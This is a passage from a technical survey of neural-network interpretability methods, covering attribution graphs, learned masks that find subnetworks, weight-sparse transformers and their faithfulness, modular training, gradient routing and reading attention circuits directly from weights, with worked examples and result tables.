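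The developers respond by grouping related features by hand. In one prompt, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the fact that the word starts with D matters for the acronym. Grouping makes the graph readable, but it takes judgement and may lose information. It also makes graphs hard to compare, since different members of a group can be active on different prompts. A smaller dictionary would split features less but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues expect dictionaries with both general and specific features to be a better solution.

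Neurons avoid this problem because their number is fixed. Ameisen and colleagues got better scores from transcoders than from neurons, but they expect graphs of neurons to give useful results too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims in its title that such graphs can be small.

### Influence without computation

Bushnaq and colleagues also object that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them. They make the same criticism of their own attribution graphs.

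Consider a feature that receives 1 from each of two earlier features. It has an activation function of the kind Ameisen and colleagues use, which passes on the input if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives 0. Both edges are 1 and the feature's strength is 2, whatever the threshold below 2. The interaction is different:

| Threshold | Both present | One present | Neither present | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
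| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The edges alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a researcher with the transcoder can, either by looking up the threshold or by removing one input and running the replacement model again.

A larger gap is that the graphs omit inactive features. The companion paper found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features that promote declining to answer. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are missing from the graph, although their absence helps explain the answer. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The graphs would also omit backup components that stay inactive until another component fails.

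Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a graph is valid only near the prompt it was made for, and compare it to approximating a curve with a straight line at one point. They eventually want a set of features and connections that holds for every prompt. They came closest with addition, where they could check all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and most connections made sense. Even there, they first mislabelled features because they relied on ordinary text. For example, they thought the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 represented any sum ending in 5.

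## Finding subnetworks with learned masks

An attribution graph describes a network's computation on one prompt, but the network's weights are the same for every prompt. If a small subset of the weights can do a whole task alone, it may explain the network's behaviour on all of that task's inputs. To find such a subset, researchers freeze a trained network and learn a mask that sets as many weights as possible to zero while preserving the function they want to study.

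*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found that pruning uncovers subnetworks that, when trained in isolation from the start, reach about the same test accuracy as the full network in a similar number of steps. The methods below also look for subnetworks, but they leave the weights at their trained values and test what a subnetwork can do without further training.

### How to train a mask

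Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, mask individual weights instead of neurons. They compare neurons to wires: two functions can use the same neuron but compute its value with different weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network on its full task, then freeze the weights.
2. Choose a target task, such as only the addition problems for a network that can add and multiply.
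3. Give each weight w a trainable number l, its logit. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), which starts at 0.9.
4. Draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)). The mask value b is 1 if s is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
5. Replace each weight w by w × b and measure the error on the target task.
6. Adjust the logits by gradient descent to reduce the error plus α times the sum of the logits. This penalty pushes down the logit of any weight that the task does not need.
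7. At the end, keep the weights for which σ(l) is above 0.5.

Step 4 is Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. The noise is distributed so that b equals 1 with probability exactly σ(l), so a weight with l = 2 stays in 88% of the samples. Rounding s to b would normally block gradient descent, because a tiny change in s almost never changes b. A straight-through estimator avoids this by running the network with b but computing the gradient as if the mask value were s. The mask has to be binary because values between 0 and 1 could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

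If α is too small, the mask keeps unnecessary weights, and two tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task, where accuracy should hardly fall.

A simpler method is to silence one weight at a time and keep the weights with the largest effects. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) does this in networks trained to be sparse. Like ablating attention heads one at a time, this method can miss weights that compensate for each other's removal, whereas a learned mask tests sets of weights together.

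### Specialization and reuse

Csordás and colleagues look for two properties. A network specializes if it uses different subsets of weights for very different functions. It reuses weights if it uses the same subset to perform the same function in two places.

To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. To test reuse, they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs.

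The table gives the accuracy of the feedforward networks in percent. The last column gives an estimate of the interaction I between two components, the subset and all the remaining weights, assuming that a network with no weights would have chance accuracy of 1%.

| Subset found for | Tested on | All weights | Subset only | Subset removed | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Addition | 100 | 100 | 13 | −12 |
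| Addition | Multiplication | 100 | 0 | 69 | 32 |
| Multiplication | Addition | 100 | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Multiplication | Multiplication | 100 | 100 | 17 | −16 |
| Pair 1 | Pair 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | −19 |
| Pair 1 | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 94 | 6 |

Each operation's subset of weights is useless for the other operation, which is evidence of specialization. When only the addition subset remained, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. But the subsets are not independent, since removing the multiplication subset reduced accuracy on addition to 20%. The interaction of 80 means addition needs weights from both inside and outside that subset. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers.

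Intersection over union, a common measure of overlap, is the number of shared weights divided by the number that either task uses. It can be misleading here because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition used, the score would be only 1/3.8, or about 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller subset, which would give 1 in that case.

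Removing the subset of weights for pair 1 left 94% accuracy on pair 2, so the network had apparently learned addition twice instead of reusing the same weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether two tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they involve the same operation. They suspect that routing is the obstacle. To reuse one adder, the network would have to convert both pairs to the same format and send each result to the right place, using the same kind of weights that do the arithmetic.

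To check whether the method could detect reuse, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the pairs were indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

The separate inputs and outputs still exaggerate the effect. A mask for pair 1 removes the weights that read pair 2, so it would fail on pair 2 even if the hidden layers were shared. When the researchers removed pair 1's subset only from the hidden layers and kept the input and output weights that the full task needs, accuracy was 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2. The separation is still clear, but the second adder works less well.

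In another test, they removed the same hidden weights but left the input and output layers unmasked. Accuracy was around 90% on both pairs, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The network therefore seems to contain several subnetworks that can add the same pair. As with the OR unit, a size penalty discourages the mask from keeping more than one of them, so the mask can find one sufficient subset without finding them all.

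### Does the mask find a function or create one?

Choosing which weights to remove is a form of learning, and Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform tasks fairly well. To check their own masks, they applied them to only the early or only the late layers and left the others intact. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case, so the masked layers still produced values that the intact ones could use. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double addition task with its early layers masked. They suspect that this network combined several pathways and that the mask had cut some of them in half.

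In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) compared trained networks directly with random ones. To test whether a language model represents grammar, researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, on its activations. But the probe may succeed because it learned the grammar itself. In subnetwork probing, a mask over the model's own weights replaces most of the probe, leaving only a simple output layer.

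The mask values follow the hard concrete distribution. For each weight or group of weights, the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes

S = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1))

Training adjusts θ, while β controls how sharply S moves towards 0 or 1. The second formula stretches S slightly beyond the range 0 to 1 and clips the result, so Z is exactly 0 if S is below about 0.083 and exactly 1 if S is above about 0.917. Gradients can pass through values in between without a straight-through estimator. A penalty on the probability that Z is not zero keeps the subnetwork small.

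Cao and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from Google, on three tasks. The table compares masks over neurons with a probe that has one hidden layer. For the last two columns, they replaced some or all of BERT's weights with random ones.

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
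| | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

For sentence structure, the subnetwork lost 32.6 points when the layers were random, so most of its advantage must come from what BERT had learned. For parts of speech, it lost only 5.9 points, so we can learn little about the trained layers from the 93.4%. A mask's score on a trained network is hard to interpret without the score on a random one.

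The masks also indicate where in the network a task depends on trained weights. In trained BERT, the subnetworks for parts of speech were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for sentence structure were higher, and those for names were higher still. In the random model, the weights kept by the masks were spread evenly across the layers.

### Subnetworks for parts of a task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subnetworks that carry out the steps of a single task. In one experiment, a network was given four images of two shapes each and had to pick the odd one out. In the other three images, one shape was inside the other and in contact with it. The network could check "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the results, or learn a template for the combination. Lepori and colleagues say that a network has structural compositionality if it implements subroutines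 such as these checks in separate subnetworks.

They first trained the network on the full rule, then froze it and trained a mask on a version of the task in which only "inside" mattered. The final test used two sets of examples. In one, the odd image failed only the "inside" condition, and in the other it failed only "contact". If the subroutines are separate, the "inside" subnetwork should do better on the first set, and the network without that subnetwork should do better on the second. A network that uses one template should show no difference.

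The researchers repeated this with other pairs of visual rules and with grammatical agreement, such as whether a singular subject has a singular verb. They used two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and a small version of BERT. They excluded a vision transformer because it never learned the full tasks well enough. The results mostly followed the pattern expected of separate subroutines, but some were mixed. In one ResNet50 task, "contact" had a compact subnetwork, while the rule about the number of shapes seemed to depend on weights throughout the network. Three of the results, including the one for the number of shapes, did not differ significantly from those of networks with random weights.

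Pretraining made the subnetworks in BERT more consistently separable but did not clearly help the image networks. The findings are compatible with the lack of reuse that Csordás and colleagues observed, because a network can separate two subroutines and still learn each of them again elsewhere. The full rule is an AND of its two subroutines, so the interaction occurs where their results are combined. The masks identify a subnetwork for each subroutine, but not the weights that combine their results.

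Separate subroutines should help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) used subnetwork probing to study this ability in a small transformer that translated English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test sentences used them to describe indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

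The whole network correctly translated 47.0% of the new sentences with indirect objects and none of those with subjects, while subnetworks reached 91.4% and 57.0%. Some weights had apparently been preventing the network from using an ability it partly had. However, Kumon and Yanaka trained each mask on other sentences of the new kind, so the search used information that the network never received in training. The subnetworks also kept roughly half to 70% of the weights in each layer, so they were not small.

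Kumon and Yanaka then erased information about grammatical structure from the activations. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced the indirect-object subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero. If the subnetwork followed the grammatical rule, erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects should have had the same effect, but the subnetwork still translated many of the sentences correctly. They conclude that it relies partly on a shortcut, which the model learned early in training. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task therefore does not show that the subnetwork uses the expected algorithm.

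### Masks over connections

Masks can also select connections between attention heads and MLP layers. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge from component j to component i a mask value zⱼᵢ. If yⱼ is the output of j on the original prompt and ỹⱼ its output on a corrupted prompt, component i receives

input of i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ]

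An edge keeps its original value when z = 1 and carries the corrupted value when z = 0. The weights stay frozen while training adjusts all the mask values together, using the hard concrete distribution, to match the full model's output with few edges. This takes a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of original and corrupted values, so the model has to store all earlier outputs separately instead of adding them to one residual stream.

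Edge pruning can account for which other edges remain, unlike edge attribution patching. Like ACDC, it should keep both inputs of an AND unit but only one input of an OR unit, so it can miss backups.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, removing about 96.6% of the edges with each. The divergence column shows how far the circuit's output was from the full model's. Choosing randomly between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69.

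| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge pruning also found circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges in its graph. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False", given either an instruction or three worked examples. With the instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.3%, compared with 82.0% for the full model. With worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.3%, compared with 89.3% for the full model.

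The two circuits shared 653 edges. These edges alone scored 72.5% with instructions and 68.3% with examples, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap. Even so, Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region of the circuit.

### What overlap means

How much subnetworks overlap depends on what the mask selects. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained masks over the activations of a transformer that performs ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing or repeating them. Similar operations had overlapping circuits, and the circuits for several longer operations could also copy a string. Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits to perform operations that neither circuit had been selected for.

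This looks like the reuse that was missing from double addition, but the string operations share their inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues would expect reuse in that case. Two operations can also use the same neuron with different weights, so overlap between activations does not show that the weights overlap.

Two functions can be separable even when they share neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied networks whose individual neurons were not specialized. They could still disrupt syntax and semantics separately in language models by ablating different subspaces, even though the two used overlapping populations of neurons. A mask that can only keep or remove whole neurons would miss this separation.

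Removing a subset and measuring the damage is more informative than counting shared weights, because a few shared weights may be essential and many may hardly matter. But this gives only one number for the whole subset, so we can't tell from the interaction of 80 in the table which weights depend on one another or what they compute together. The result also applies only to the kind of ablation used. A subset that works when the other weights are set to zero may fail when they are ablated in a different way.

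### Choosing the target task

Researchers have to choose the target task in advance because they train the mask to reduce errors on that task. Without a target, only the size penalty would remain, and the best mask would remove everything. Training the mask on the network's full task would find the weights the network needs overall but would not divide them by function.

Csordás and colleagues recommend choosing a target task that is part of the original training data, so that the subnetwork does not have to generalize to a new task, and for which removing the subnetwork should have a measurable effect. This works well for addition and multiplication, because the researcher already knows which two functions to look for. But the network may be divided differently. If both operations used a common subnetwork to process the last digits, the two masks would overlap there, but the overlap would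 not show what that subnetwork does. To find it, researchers would first have to think of using last digits as a separate target task. Lepori and colleagues name this as a limit of their method and suggest looking for functional subnetworks without specifying the subroutines.

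## Training networks to form sparse or modular subnetworks

Ordinary training optimizes for accurate predictions, regardless of how the network computes them. One function can therefore spread over thousands of neurons, and two functions can share weights, which makes subnetworks hard to find after training. Researchers can instead build in sparse or modular structure during training by adding an inductive bias, a constraint or penalty that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If this works, they either know in advance where a function is or have far fewer connections to examine.

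### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. A post by a member of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, adds that zeroing weights guarantees that there are few connections and that none of them exist only because feature directions overlap.

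Training works as follows:

1. Start with a dense transformer, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and update the weights as usual.
2. After each update, keep the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. If half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 may stay, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6.
3. Lower the share of nonzero weights steadily over the first half of training, down to about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models.

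A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimizer updates all the weights before each cut. Gao and colleagues also limited activations so that, in most places in the network, about a quarter were nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks that require a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over the circuit's possible nodes, which are the model's smallest parts: single neurons, single channels in an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. The nonzero weights between nodes are the circuit's edges. Each task's mask is the same for every prompt and token position. They replaced the activation of each removed node with its mean over the training data, and searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15,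 which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right token.

### A circuit for closing strings

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the prompt, where a positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

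The two neurons interact because the head multiplies its attention by the value it copies. Suppose the prompt has ten tokens and the classifier's value is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. With the detector, the head attends only to the mark and outputs 1. Without the detector, it attends to all ten tokens equally and outputs 0.1. Without the classifier, it outputs 0 with or without the detector. The interaction is I = 1 − 0 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.9. Ablation could measure this number, but the circuit also shows the multiplication that produces it.

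Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an open-bracket signal over the whole context and treats a high average as a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the full, unpruned model did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it mistake a flat list for a nested one. These predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its low loss, because the search did not select the circuit for its ability to make them.

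Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they interpreted for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. The four main components of the string circuit (two neurons and two attention channels) have 41 edges, 9 of them in the circuit, so it may be possible to find this circuit without a task. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without data from the task.

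### Smaller circuits and their cost

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted its training data equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable. When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero, circuits became smaller but predictions became worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better, because the model could arrange its connections in more ways and each neuron had fewer connections. However, they could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge.

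Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, for both training and use. GPUs do most of their arithmetic in units built to multiply dense matrices, and these units are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. An H100 GPU performs about 989 trillion operations per second in these units and about 60 trillion outside them. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

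### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Activations with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable for some tasks but not all. In early experiments, circuits that survived resampling ablation were also much harder to find than circuits that survived mean ablation.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on small two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was less consistent on a task about question marks. Drori then found several signs that pruning can create a circuit the model does not use:

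- **A nonsense task:** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that continued "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about a man with "is". The model had never learned this rule. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention:** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had lost that pattern and attended to all tokens equally, relying on value channels that were active only on names.
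- **Changed roles:** One node responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned one.
- **Different generalization:** Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two people always had different genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Many pruned circuits nevertheless used that rule and were almost always wrong.

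The final normalization partly explains the problem, as it does with self-repair. It amplifies the signal that remains after pruning, so even a weak signal can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the normalization factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. The results therefore do not show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong, and Gao and colleagues' successful predictions about brackets are evidence that at least their bracket circuit is right. Drori also stresses that the fault lies in the pruning and is only weak evidence about sparse training itself. A commenter on the post proposes a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit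 to ablate, so that a circuit fails if it depends on removing exactly the right combination of other nodes.

### Interpreting single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid both tasks and pruning. They take one nonzero weight in an MLP layer and try to describe the inputs on which it matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at each position in a body of text.
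2. Show a language model the passages responsible for 90% of the total change. Ask it for 100 short Python functions that could pick out such positions, for example by checking whether the current token is "import" or "from".
3. For each function f, restore the weight only where f is true and measure the loss. Then restore it only where f is false and measure again.

Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L(f) and L(not f) the losses from step 3. The scores are

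recovery = (L₁ − L(f)) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = (L₁ − L(not f)) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where f is true gives 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.008, the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes functions that succeed by being true almost everywhere.

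When a language model writes 100 functions, one may fit by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each best-fitting function on new text. The strictest measure counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples is reliably high. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
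| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

About 12% of the weights in an ordinary dense model also pass the weak test, so sparsity does not explain the whole 37.3%. Very few of the dense models' weights pass the strict test, which still shows a clear difference between the sparse and dense models. The abstract's figure of 12 to 31% is higher than the strict rates. Using other language models to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

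The comparison may not isolate the effect of sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's dense model as having the same architecture as the sparse one, but Drori's post lists a width of 128 for the dense model and at least 1,024 for the sparse ones. By the strict measure, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model remain unexplained. Some may have roles that a short function cannot express. One weight in the string circuit scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

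Ablating a single weight shows when that weight matters, but not what it computes. It can still reveal more than a neuron's activation. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. Like other single ablations, the test can miss weights that compensate for each other.

### Penalizing long connections

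Weight sparsity limits the number of connections but not their arrangement. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which also encourages connected neurons to be close together. They assign every neuron a position in space, with each layer as a row, and train the network to reduce

prediction error + λ × sum over connections of (length × |weight|)

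The penalty on a weight of 0.5 is four times as large for a connection of length 2 as for one of length 0.5. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent can leave some long connections in place, so the method also regularly swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with all their weights, if this reduces the total penalty. A swap does not change what the network computes.

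A small network trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from four inputs split into two unconnected modules, one for each formula. Another network, trained to add numbers modulo 59, formed three modules, and removing one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This drop suggests that each module supplies only part of the evidence, so modules that look separate can still interact strongly in the output. Liu and colleagues compare the result to majority voting, but if each module could find the answer alone, the remaining two should usually still have been right.

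The penalty lowered accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and left it at 100% on modular addition. On one formula, however, it raised the error more than tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor, usually within minutes. Randomly changing the starting weights by about one millionth noticeably changed the connections in the trained network's later layers, so the penalty favours modular solutions in general but does not determine which one the network learns.

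A clusterability loss divides the neurons into clusters and penalizes weights between clusters, instead of using distances. Ordinary training may already provide a starting point, since Liu and colleagues cite work by Filan and others that found some modularity in ordinary networks. But the loss controls only where the weights are. As the three addition modules show, we would still have to test whether the clusters perform separate functions.

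### Gradient routing

Researchers who already know which function they want to isolate can decide where the network learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which training examples update which parts of the network. They replace an activation a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient, so the output equals a for any value of m. The example updates the earlier weights through this activation as usual if m = 1, but not if m = 0. The researchers choose m separately for each part of the network and each kind of data.

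Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder trained only on the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, which means the second half contained little of the information needed to tell those digits apart.

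In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6–18. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words that they had not routed, an effect they call absorption. They propose that features learned from the routed examples also help to predict related ones, so the network has less need to learn the same features elsewhere.

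Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. In one experiment, stories about forests were routed to extra neurons, which were then deleted. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled stories out of training, but performance on other stories was worse.

A larger experiment shows that routing does not guarantee a clean separation. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so the rest of the model depended on them for much more than virology. After brief fine-tuning on general text and then on two virology texts, the increase was 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on general web text. The model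 recovered its general ability more fully than its knowledge of virology. This is good evidence of localization, but it appeared only after the model had adjusted to the deletion.

### Training in a chosen algorithm

The strongest bias specifies the algorithm itself. In Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, interchange interventions serve as training examples. The researchers choose an algorithm and an alignment map, then train the weights to produce the output that the algorithm predicts after each intervention:

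loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of error between N(b; h ← h(s)) and A(b; p ← p(s))

If this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for the variable p.

One of their examples is a network that computes AND from two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output means "true". The network is right on all four inputs, but h₁ and h₂ do not store x₁ and x₂ separately. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0). If h₁ represented only x₁, patching it from the source should make the network act as if both inputs were 1 and answer "true". The network instead computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which is "false". Over all pairs and both variables, 26 of 32 interventions (81.25%) give the predicted answer. All 32 do after a single training update, which raises the weight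 from x₁ to h₁ to about 0.50 and slightly changes several others.

Geiger and colleagues applied interchange intervention training to image recognition, navigation instructions and reasoning about sentences. In one task, the network receives images of four handwritten digits, and the value of the first determines which of the other three it should identify. They report that networks trained this way generalized better and matched the chosen algorithms more closely than networks trained on additional tasks or with added training examples, the two alternatives they tested.

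This method gives the most precise control over which components interact and how, but it only works if researchers already know a suitable algorithm. It also cannot show what a network would have learned without the extra training.

### Do the results apply to dense networks?

The main objection to this approach is that the new networks may work differently from the ones people use. This matters less for gradient routing and interchange intervention training, because people could use the resulting networks directly. Weight-sparse transformers are too inefficient for that, so their value depends largely on what people can learn from them about dense models. But a dense model can use superposition and thousands of weak connections for a task that a sparse model has to do in a simpler way.

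Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models work similarly. Dense models of similar capability also made errors on long nested lists, as the researchers had predicted from the sparse circuit. Sparse and dense models also tended to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random initializations. The first result is more informative, because two models could do poorly on the same tokens while using different methods.

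Their more direct response is to train a sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense one. The bridges are pairs of learned maps before every attention and MLP layer. One map in each pair translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other translates in the opposite direction. Training penalizes inaccurate translations. It also runs hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other, and penalizes differences between their output and the dense model's.

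To test the bridges, the researchers took a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark and calculated how its value would change if a double mark became a single one. They used the bridge to convert this change into a change in the dense model's activations, which they then added to the dense model. Its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

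These experiments show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that influences the right answer, but not that the dense model computes this information in the same way as the sparse model or uses the same connections. Transcoders have the same problem. Both experiments used four-layer models and simple choices between two tokens.

Gao and colleagues also hope to train a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for circuits that recur at every scale. This would help explain dense models only if they learn the same circuits, which Gao and colleagues consider plausible but have not shown. It would also require a way to keep larger sparse models interpretable. They suggest another option that would take less compute, which is to bridge a dense model only on a narrow but important kind of input, such as requests it should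 refuse. The resulting circuits would explain the dense model only on those inputs.

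## Reading feature interactions from the weights

Most of the methods described so far depend on the inputs that researchers choose, so their results may not hold for other inputs. But a network's weights, together with its nonlinear functions, determine every interaction it can perform, including those on inputs nobody has tried. Some researchers start from the weights and use algebra to work out which features interact. This is easiest for attention heads, because most of what they compute is linear.

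### Attention heads

An attention head does two separate calculations. Let x be the residual stream vector at the current token and s the vector at an earlier token. Then

attention score = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K s

vector copied from s = W_O W_V s

An attention head's W_Q, W_K and W_V matrices produce its queries, keys and values, and W_O writes the head's output into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call W_QᵀW_K the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V the output-value circuit, which determines what it copies. Anyone with the weights can compute both matrices without running the model.

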